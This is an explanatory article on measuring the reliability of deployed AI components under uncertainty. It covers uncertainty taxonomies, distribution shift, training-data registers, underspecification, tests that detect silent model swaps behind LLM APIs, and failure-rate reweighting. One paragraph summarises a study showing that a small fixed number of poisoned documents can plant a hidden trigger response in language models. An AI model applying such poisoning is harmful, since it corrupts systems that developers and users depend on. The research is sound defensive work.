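# Uncertainty about how AI components perform once deployed: its effect on system reliability and how to measure it

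## What is not known about an AI component in use

An AI component is a trained model, together with the code that feeds it data and runs it, that does one job inside a larger system. It may detect pedestrians in a car's camera images or sort scans in a hospital. Before release, engineers measure its performance on reference data, which are inputs whose correct answers (labels) are already known. After release, the inputs are unlabelled, and nobody controls how often each kind appears. The deployment gap is the difference between the measured performance and the performance in use. This gap affects everything that depends on the component's output, so stating the reliability of the whole system requires an estimate of it.

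### Why nobody can fully specify a trained component

A programmer who writes a speed limiter starts from a rule, such as "cut the power above 20 km/h", and a tester can check the program against it. Nobody can write such a rule for recognising an obstacle in an image. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take about $10^{24082}$ forms. Nearly all are noise, but no written rule separates the ones that show a person from the ones that show a puddle. Developers therefore collect labelled examples and let an algorithm adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) until the outputs match the labels well enough. The model's behaviour on every other input is a generalisation from those examples. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI*, concludes that engineers can only partly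 specify such a component and cannot assure that it will behave as they expect in all cases.

The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the data as the specification. Since no one can collect data for every combination of inputs, the specification is always incomplete. An assumption of smoothness has to fill the gaps, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. The report adds that smoothness is inherently difficult to achieve for some learning algorithms.

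Safety engineering was developed for a different kind of component. Rueß and Burton point out in *Safe AI* (2022) that current certification regimes require a correct and complete specification before operation begins. Ordinary software rarely has one either, but a bug in it is usually a departure from something that somebody wrote down, and an engineer who finds the faulty line can reason about every input that passes through it. When a classifier overlooks a person in a grey coat, the error may not come from any faulty line of code.

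### Data, parameters and performance

Ignorance about the data means not knowing what the training examples contained. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its builders presumably had not noticed that snow appeared mostly in the pictures of bears. A test on pictures from the same collection would probably not have exposed the problem, because those pictures would have had the same pattern.

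Ignorance about the parameters means not knowing which version of the model produced a given output. This matters for Tesla's camera-based driving system, "Full Self-Driving". In March 2026 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, stepped up its investigation of the system after nine crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, after the pedestrian's death Tesla updated the function meant to detect poor camera visibility, and later analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Such an update may change the model's parameters, the code around them or both. A failure rate pooled over the old and new versions describes neither, so anyone estimating the rate from the crash record has to know which version each car was running.

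Ignorance about performance means not knowing how often the component fails on the inputs it now receives. The Tesla case is also an example of this. Tesla told the regulator that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged. NHTSA's investigators, quoted by Jalopnik, think this could have led to under-reporting. The count of nine crashes is therefore a minimum, and it can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing how far the cars drove in glare, fog and dust.

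### Two ways to classify the uncertainty

Kläs and A. M. Vollmer divide uncertainty into three layers by source. *Model fit* is the error that remains when the model receives good input of the kind its developers built it for. *Data quality* covers the additional error from poor-quality input. *Scope compliance* is the likelihood that the current input falls within the conditions the developers built and tested the model for.

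Kläs explains the layers with a traffic-sign recogniser whose intended scope is all valid signs in Germany, as seen from passenger cars in 2016. Its mistakes on sharp, well-lit pictures of those signs fall under model fit. Additional mistakes caused by low resolution, bad light or poor focus fall under data quality. If someone drives the car in the United States, the model is outside its scope and the error rate from the German test is no longer guaranteed. The model can also end up outside its scope within Germany, which introduced, changed or dropped more than 40 signs in 2017.

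This scheme is useful because it links each layer to a specific task. A held-out test set measures fit. For data quality, engineers have to record the condition of each input and relate it to the errors. For scope, they have to monitor known limits, such as place and date, and detect novel inputs where the limits are unknown. The scheme has had some uptake. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, about a German specification for quantifying uncertainty in machine learning, lists a classification of sources of uncertainty among its contents and refers to Kläs and Vollmer for it. This is weak evidence of independent approval, because Kläs works at the institute and was deputy chairman of the group behind the specification.

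A second scheme starts from what the modeller knows. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) explains it with an imaginary universe of two planets. If an observer records only how often each planet appears in each region of space, its position at a given moment is a matter of chance. This is *aleatory* uncertainty. The frequencies are also inexact, because the observer has seen the planets a limited number of times. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence could reduce. *Ontological* uncertainty is the possibility that the model leaves out something relevant altogether, such as a third planet that makes the other two move in a way that neither the frequencies nor Newton's laws for two bodies can explain.

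They carry the idea over to a camera that sorts objects into cars and pedestrians. Their illustrative figures are 60% cars, 30% pedestrians and 10% objects of a kind that the developers did not foresee. The camera reports nothing for 4.5% of the cars and pedestrians and for 70% of the unforeseen objects. A little arithmetic on these figures is instructive:

- overlooked cars and pedestrians: 0.9 × 0.045 = 4.05% of all encounters;
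- overlooked objects of unforeseen kinds: 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of all encounters.

So a tenth of the encounters accounts for nearly two thirds of the overlooked objects. The figures are only a sketch, and the probabilities for unforeseen objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1. The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which has to come from judgement because nobody can count objects of a kind nobody has thought of.

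Gansch and Adee also sort the responses:

- *Prevention* avoids the uncertainty, for instance by a simpler design or a narrower operational design domain (the stated set of conditions in which the system should work).
- *Removal* reduces it, through safety analysis during development and through field observation after release.
- *Tolerance* lets the system live with it, for instance with overlapping sensors that have different weaknesses, or with models that output their own uncertainty.
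- *Forecasting* estimates how much of it remains, so that someone can decide whether to release the product.

They would put prevention first. They doubt that tolerance can do much about ontological uncertainty, because designers can only build in what they know, so they prefer to address it through field observation. That is sensible, but it means that vehicles are already in use when they first encounter an unforeseen object.

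The two schemes agree on what matters most for measurement, that a test gives information only about the conditions it sampled. More images from those conditions will not settle how the model performs under others. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) counts doubt about a model's domain of validity as epistemic, yet notes that more data from the original domain do not remove it. Reducing it typically requires new data, recalibration or explicit knowledge of the new domain.

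Otherwise the two sets of categories do not correspond one to one. Model fit includes irreducible error, which is aleatory, and errors from too simple a model or too small a training sample, which are epistemic. Failures of scope compliance can be epistemic, such as using a recogniser for German road signs on an American road, which is a foreseeable problem, or ontological, such as meeting a kind of vehicle that no one had imagined.

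Kläs and Vollmer don't address whether further evidence would help, which a manager with a testing budget would want to know. An input can also be within scope and still be unfamiliar to the model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) compares two signs that a European car might encounter. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in so few training images that the model never learned it. A check on place and date would detect that the car was on a Chinese road, but it would not flag the rare European sign.

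Gansch and Adee's scheme has the opposite weakness, because it does not tell a tester which images to collect. They concede that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. The border between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is no clearer, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls it a modelling choice. Misses that look random may stop looking random once somebody logs the light level. Khan, Beena and colleagues, who surveyed 186 studies of computer-controlled physical systems in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), likewise find the aleatory–epistemic distinction useful but too coarse for the way engineers discuss and manage uncertainty. Both schemes also take the component as given, so neither covers doubt about which data shaped the model or which version is running.

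### What can change after release

If $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the correct answer, $P(X)$ is the mix of inputs and $P(Y|X)$ is the relation between an input and its correct answer.

In a *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y|X)$ stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night. The images are darker, but a person in them should still be labelled as a person. In a *concept shift*, $P(Y|X)$ changes, as when an authority gives an existing road sign a new meaning. In a *label shift*, some answers become more or less common, while the inputs that belong to each answer look the same as before.

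A *pipeline fault* changes how data are recorded or processed on their way to the model, while the world stays the same. Hodge and colleagues classify such faults as covariate shift; one of their examples is a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. That classification seems wrong by their own definition. Suppose a model has to warn of ice and receives the number 30. The correct answer is "no ice" if the number is in Celsius, but it may well be "ice" if the number is in Fahrenheit, where 30 is just below freezing. The same input now has a different correct answer, so $P(Y|X)$ has changed as well. A separate name is useful in practice because the remedy is to repair the pipeline, and retraining the model on the faulty data could hide the fault.

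A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9 each, about 900 should be correct. The National Academies stress that calibration depends on an assumed mix of inputs in deployment, so a shift in that mix can make the model's confidence inaccurate.

The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component meets in use. The operational design domain lists the conditions and the profile adds how often each one occurs, so two sites can share a domain and have quite different profiles. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) adds probabilities to such lists for this reason: without them, its authors argue, the lists cannot account for the statistical nature of AI systems. The profile is also what gives "how often does it fail?" an exact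 meaning. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines the failure rate per use as

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

where $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the operational profile and $I(x)$ is 1 if the model gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. In words, $\lambda$ is the probability that the component gives a wrong output on the next input from real operation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use the name "probability of misclassification per input", or pmi. A model can stay exactly as it was, with the same $I(x)$, and still have a new failure rate because the profile has moved.

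### An invented example: the port vehicle

Suppose that a driverless vehicle carries containers around a port and must stop for obstacles. A classifier examines the images from its camera. The vehicle and all its numbers are invented. Before release, engineers tested the classifier on 10,000 images that each showed an obstacle:

| Condition | Test images | Missed | Miss rate | Share of obstacles in use |
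|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | about half |
| Night | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | about half |
| Fog, by day or night | 0 | – | unknown | some |
| All | 10,000 | 170 | 1.7% | |

The engineers reported a miss rate of 1.7%. This is an average of the miss rates by day (1%) and at night (8%), weighted by the shares of day and night obstacles in the test set (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%). In the port, half the obstacles appear at night. With this covariate shift, the same two rates give an average of 4.5%, provided that nights in the port look like the nights in the test.

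Fog is harder, because there is no rate to reweight. It may well lie inside the operational design domain, if the port works in all weathers, but the test did not cover it, so scope compliance fails. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) defines certainty as a lower bound on the probability of a correct output that can be justified from the present state of knowledge, and uncertainty as its complement. With no fog images and no other evidence, the only justifiable bound is zero, so the uncertainty is 100%. That is different from a failure probability of 100%, which would mean that the classifier misses every obstacle in fog. The true miss rate there might be 3% or 60%.

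The engineers do not know the classifier's miss rate in use or how often the vehicle will fail to stop. These rates will differ because the camera takes many images of an obstacle as the vehicle approaches, and the classifier may miss it in several images in a row. The test results are relevant to either rate only if the vehicle uses the same classifier that the engineers tested.

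## Establishing what data shaped the model and which model is running

Before estimating a failure rate, the port engineers need to find out where their images came from and whether the vehicle runs the classifier they tested. Tracing the data is mostly record-keeping, and so is tracing the model if the engineers run it themselves. If they rent a model from a supplier who returns only its answers, they have to use statistics to infer which model produced those answers.

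### A register of the training data

A data register is a table with one row per fact. It should cover at least the source of the data, the period and place of collection, the labelling method, overlap with the test sets and known exclusions. Each row has a status: *known* if somebody can produce a record, *assumed* if people believe it but nobody has checked, and *unknown* otherwise. The last column lists the reliability claim that depends on the entry. Engineers can leave out a row if no claim depends on it. If an important claim depends on an *unknown* row, they should investigate that row first.

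Here are four invented rows for the port vehicle:

| Fact | Entry | Status | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period and place of collection | April to September, at two of the port's four terminals | Known (camera logs) | The miss rates of 1% by day and 8% at night also hold in winter and at the other two terminals |
| Labelling method | Two people marked the obstacles in every image, working separately | Assumed (the contract required it, but nobody checked) | The test set contains the hard obstacles as well as the easy ones |
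| Overlap with the test set | Some test images may come from the same drives as training images | Unknown | The miss rates apply to obstacles that are new to the classifier |
| Exclusions | Staff deleted images with fog or a dirty lens before labelling | Known (project notes) | The overall miss rate holds in all weathers |

A status of "known" can mean that the engineers know data is missing. They know that nobody collected images in winter and that somebody deleted the foggy images, so the claims in those two rows have no support until new images arrive.

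The labelling row matters for testing as well as training. The National Academies point out that a wrong label, or a missing or badly placed box around an object, in a training image can worsen a model's performance. In a test set, the same mistake distorts the measurement of that performance. The engineers tested the classifier only on images in which a labeller had marked an obstacle. If the labellers overlooked dark shapes at night, those images never entered the test, and the true miss rate at night is probably above 8%.

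Overlap between test and training images can make the measured miss rate too low. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 night images are near-copies of training images, because the camera took them a fraction of a second apart, and the classifier gets all 200 right. The 80 misses then fall on the other 800 images, so the miss rate on new obstacles is 10%. If half of the obstacles appear at night, the estimated average miss rate in use rises from 4.5% to 5.5%.

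The National Academies want developers to specify a learned component by the amount of training data and the "dimensions of variability" that the data must show, so the register should have rows for these too. For other vehicles on a road, the dimensions might be height, width, colour and speed. The National Academies also warn that a model trained on simulated images can do worse on real ones. The register should include the number of training examples from each group, because learning methods tend to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A medical model trained on a university hospital's patients may therefore make more errors in a veterans' hospital, where cases that were rare in the training data are common. The National Academies recommend that the team checking the system draw up its data requirements separately from the team building it. Two people could likewise fill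 in the register independently, and any row they disagree on would be "assumed" at best.

### What a complete register would leave open

Even if every row were marked "known", the engineers still couldn't deduce how the classifier behaves, because the same data can produce many different models. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so changing the seed produces a different model.

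In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many distinct models that do equally well on the test set. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They then tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on versions that were corrupted, for instance with blur or artificial fog, but that people can still recognise.

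*Facing Failure to Generalize*, on the website deeplearning.ai, reports that the standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 models was 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on the corrupted ones. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, two models picked at random would differ on average by about 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 2.7 points on the corrupted one. A model's accuracy on one set did not correlate with its accuracy on the other, so choosing the best model on ordinary photographs would not have helped find the best one on corrupted photographs.

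Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* describes models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers had validated these models only on randomly held-out data. When they tested the models on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, models that differed only in their random seed varied widely in performance. The researchers also stress-tested models for skin conditions across skin types.

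With underspecification, retraining on the same data with a new seed can produce a model with the same test score but a different failure rate in the field. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from a mismatch between training and deployment. If mismatch were the only problem, all the models from one procedure would presumably deteriorate alike, and a field test of one would be informative about the rest.

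The port engineers could measure some of this by training, say, ten classifiers with different seeds and comparing their answers on images from a difficult condition. If the answers varied widely, that would mean the training data do not determine behaviour in that condition. Similar answers would be weaker evidence than they seem, since all ten classifiers might have learned the same accidental pattern, like the snow behind the bears. The National Academies suggest exposing such patterns by changing the backgrounds of test images and checking whether the answers change.

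A register also describes data in bulk, but a few documents can matter a lot. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a joint study of *poisoned* training data, meaning documents that an attacker plants so that a language model learns a hidden response to a trigger phrase. They found that a small, roughly constant number of these documents was enough across the model sizes they tried, even though the larger models learned from far more clean text. The hidden response they tested was harmless nonsense, but the result means that a developer can't dismiss a doubtful source just because it makes up a tiny share of the data. An ordinary test won't reveal the problem unless it happens to include the trigger.

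### What suppliers disclose

If engineers build on someone else's model, only the supplier can fill in many of the rows, and suppliers volunteer little. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of large developers of general-purpose models, reported that average transparency had fallen since the year before. Training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

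The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in 2025. In the template, providers list the kinds of source they used, such as public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and the internet domains they scraped most. These details help fill in the source row. However, copyright holders are among the template's main intended readers, and it does not cover label quality or overlap with a buyer's test set.

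Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 of the same Act will require makers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The Act separately requires them to monitor such systems after sale. A declared accuracy is less useful to a buyer who doesn't know how the system was tested. A correct figure of 98.3% for the port classifier would hide the gap between its day and night accuracy, so the buyer should ask for the counts by condition and recalculate the average for the conditions at their own site.

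### How outputs change under an unchanged model name

A model's name does not determine its outputs. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) counts configurable thresholds, as well as trained weights, among the uncertain parameters of a system in operation. The port vehicle presumably has such a threshold and stops when the classifier's score for "obstacle" exceeds it. If a technician raises the threshold, the vehicle will miss more obstacles even though the weights have not changed.

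The crudest way a provider can change a deployed model is to replace it with a different one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Together AI, a company that hosts language models. In January 2026, it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion. Together AI announced the change in a public log, but a customer who didn't read the log would have received the new model's answers under the old model's name.

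Quantisation stores the same model's weights at lower precision, which saves memory and money. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. If these lie 0.1 apart between −0.75 and 0.75, a weight of 0.3712 becomes 0.35. Many such rounding errors together shift the model's scores a little, which is most likely to change the answer when two candidates were nearly tied.

The software that serves a model also affects its output. A language model produces a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and the software then draws one. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Providers may also exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add hidden instructions to every request, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, mentions a model developer whose own service seems to apply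 a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that have already appeared.

Even with all of this fixed, hardware and workload affect the result, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds to 1,001. A server that handles requests in batches may add in a different order depending on how many other requests arrive at the same moment, and the next request may go to a different kind of chip. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks, and the probabilities the model returned for the next token kept fluctuating around their averages.

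These problems are manageable for the port vehicle. The engineers can compute a hash of the weights file and log it with every trip, along with the software version, the chip and the stopping threshold. The hash is a short code that will almost certainly differ if even one bit of the file changes. They can also replay a fixed set of stored images on each vehicle and compare the scores with those from the test bench, allowing for small rounding differences. Images that score close to the threshold would make the most sensitive check, because their answers would change first.

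### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

A customer who rents a language model cannot hash its weights to check which model is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why comparing the model's benchmark score with the published one can also fail to expose a quantised model. Rate limits and budgets usually keep auditors from repeating a benchmark often enough to separate a small loss of accuracy from noise. If the provider doesn't disclose the temperature, a slightly low score could also be due to the temperature setting.

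Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole answers instead. Their method is a two-sample test, a standard way to check whether two collections of data come from the same probability distribution. For a model with published weights it works as follows:

1. Choose prompts that resemble the intended use. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens.
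2. Run the published weights on a trusted machine and collect reference answers, on average ten per prompt.
3. Send the same prompts to the provider, with the same settings, and collect equally many answers.
4. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
5. Combine the average similarities into one distance, $D = S_{RR} + S_{AA} - 2S_{RA}$. Here $S_{RR}$ is the average similarity between two reference answers, $S_{AA}$ that between two answers from the provider, and $S_{RA}$ that between one of each.
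6. Find out how large $D$ gets by chance, by shuffling the two collections together, splitting them at random and recalculating, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, conclude that the distributions differ.

A one-token example shows why step 5 works. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the provider's model gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the reference model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the provider's model agree with probability 0.5, as do one answer from each model. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If both models answered "yes" 80% of the time, all three probabilities of agreement would be 0.68 and the distance would be zero.

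This distance depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If one model writes "red car" or "blue van" equally often and another writes "red van" or "blue car" equally often, every position has the same mix of words and the distance is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not separate all distributions, but they chose it because more complete measures need many more answers.

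In simulations with known changes, mainly quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made), the test had a median *power* of 77.4% with ten answers per prompt. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Replacing the model was easier to detect. When the test compared characters instead of tokens, it caught every swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where power was around 75%.

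They then audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. This time they flagged a service only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference, since either would be an acceptable way to serve the model. They flagged 11. One of these, Perplexity's version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. They disclose this in the paper and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

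After an alarm, failure counts from before and after the change belong in separate estimates, as with Tesla's update. The answers may not have got worse, though. On a set of programming tasks, differences in the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between services.

Passing the test is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It warns that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Some changes are also hard to detect from the output text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an alternative method and compares it with two others, and none of the three reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

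### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Newer methods mostly extract more information from each request. Log-probability tracking (Chauvin et al., 2025) requests a single output token along with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. It averages these log-probabilities over several requests and tests whether the averages have changed. The method works only if the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable services did.

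The 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the text. It uses prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. If the model's raw scores for two tokens are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the odds between them at temperature $T$ are

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}.$$

When two answers tie, the odds between them are even at any temperature. If an update moves their scores apart by 0.01, the odds at a temperature of 0.001 become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one, and the prompt gives the same answer almost every time. A prompt with a clear favourite would not reveal the update, because the favourite wins before and after. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but limited numerical precision makes them more common. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one prompt with such a tie on 73% to 78% of 131 services, depending on how hard they looked.

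They send five of these prompts three times each. If nothing has changed and the two tokens are equally likely, each prompt has a 1/4 chance of giving the same token all three times. The chance that all five do so is about one in a thousand.

*API-TAIL* aims to detect when a provider secretly sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer is under it. An honest provider's unusual settings make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method first fits one temperature to the batch to correct for this. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected, and compares that count with what an honest provider's settings can produce.

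| Method | Needs | Reported cost | Reported sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing (Gao and colleagues) | Text and reference answers | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year if hourly | 77.4% median power; AUC of 0.67 on small changes |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | AUC of 0.92 on small changes |
| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Text at the lowest temperature | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC of 0.90 on small changes |
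| *API-TAIL* | Text and the advertised model's weights | Under $0.16 per 200 requests, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics chip | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings |

The AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test value than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures come from two related benchmarks of deliberately small changes, some no larger than a single training step. The hourly costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks used different sets of models, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.90 means little, but the difference in cost is large enough to be convincing. Almost anyone can now afford hourly checks.

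*API-TAIL* deserves more caution because the company is evaluating its own method. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on the 26 services that the company considered honest. In its comparison, the older tests detected nothing once it had calibrated them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. But the company's method also had zero power in one of the 16 settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. When another provider served that release, power was 69%. Detection therefore depends on how the provider serves the substitute as well as on which model it is, and an auditor won't know either in advance.

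Using log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 hosted services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per service per year. Using B3IT on 53 services for 23 days, they found 8 lasting changes, or roughly 2.4 per service per year. The rates aren't directly comparable because the services and alarm thresholds differed, and most of the changes are unconfirmed. Together AI's log corroborates one of the eight. In the earlier, log-probability study, two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Results also differed widely between providers, and the 19 OpenAI services showed no changes. Someone who builds on a hosted model with openly published weights should probably plan for at least one unannounced change a year.

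### Anthropic's three serving faults

Outputs can also go wrong when the provider has not changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The best-documented fault was in routing. From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to that model. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change caused more requests to be misrouted, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below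 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

A second fault, which began on 25 August, was a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. A third came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To choose tokens, the software used a fast, approximate search for the most likely candidates, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. An earlier workaround had hidden this bug until August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because its engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The postmortem does not give the share of requests affected by either of these faults.

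Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these faults for weeks. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not spoil the final answer. The evaluations were also noisy. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, which made users' complaints look like random variation, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

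A rough calculation suggests that a benchmark would have had difficulty detecting the misrouting in early August. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, chance alone moves its score with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. Sending 0.8% of the questions to the wrong server would lower the score by only about 0.6 points, even if all of those answers were wrong. Frequent small probes would have had difficulty too. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a B3IT check of 15 requests would have had an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. At a misrouting rate of 16%, that chance rises to 93%, although a check that reaches a wrong server may still not detect the fault.

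Assuming independence is optimistic, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. An evaluation could therefore run entirely on unaffected servers while some users kept getting bad answers. A single failure rate for a product built on Sonnet 4 that August would have been too low for users stuck on the wrong servers and too high for everyone else. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

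## Estimating the failure rate under real operating conditions

Even if the port engineers have confirmed that the vehicle runs the classifier they tested, their 1.7% miss rate comes from a test in which nine out of ten images showed daylight. An estimate for the port has to combine the test results with how often each condition occurs there.

### What the rate counts

The failure rate per use, $\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$, averages the error indicator $I(x)$ over the operational profile $\mathrm{Op}(x)$. Estimating it requires defining what counts as one use. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) suggest measuring an algorithm's exposure by the number of times the system calls it, and a self-driving car's by the miles it drives. For the port classifier, a use is one image. If the engineers doubled the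 camera's frame rate, the classifier would make more mistakes per hour, but its failure rate per use would stay about the same.

Estimating a failure rate also requires a definition of failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) counts every incorrect response as a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) separates false alarms from misses and adds their probabilities to get a "probability of failure per classification", or pfc. The distinction matters in the port because all 10,000 test images showed an obstacle, so the test could not measure false alarms and the 1.7% applies only to obstacle images. If one camera image in 50 showed an obstacle, a miss rate of 4.5% on those images would add only 0.09 percentage points to the failure rate over all images. Quoting that smaller figure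 without explanation would make the classifier look fifty times better. In the port calculations below, a "use" is an image that shows an obstacle.

The definition also assumes that nobody deliberately chooses inputs that cause failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) separates reliability from security for this reason. An attacker who knows which images the classifier gets wrong can show it only those images, so the average failure rate in ordinary use doesn't describe the risk from attack.

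### Reweighting the test results

The engineers did not sample their test images from $\mathrm{Op}(x)$. They sampled them from some other distribution, $\mathrm{Ref}(x)$, the mix of inputs in the reference data. Multiplying and dividing by $\mathrm{Ref}(x)$ leaves the integral unchanged:

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\frac{\mathrm{Op}(x)}{\mathrm{Ref}(x)}\,\mathrm{Ref}(x)\,dx$$

The failure rate under operating conditions is an average over the reference data in which an error on input $x$ counts $w(x) = \mathrm{Op}(x)/\mathrm{Ref}(x)$ times. With $n$ test examples, the estimate is the sum of the weights of the wrong answers, divided by $n$. This method is called importance weighting, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes its uses in training and evaluation.

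The weighting works under two conditions. First, the relation between input and correct answer, $P(Y|X)$, must be the same in use as in the test, because $I(x)$ comes from the test. Second, every input that occurs in use must have a nonzero probability of occurring in the reference data, because calculating the weight involves dividing by that probability.

The engineers don't know the probability of individual images, but they can let $x$ be either "day" or "night". Day images make up 90% of the test and 50% of use, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 90 misses by day then count as 50, and the 80 misses at night count as 400. The weighted total is 450 misses in 10,000 images, or 4.5%.

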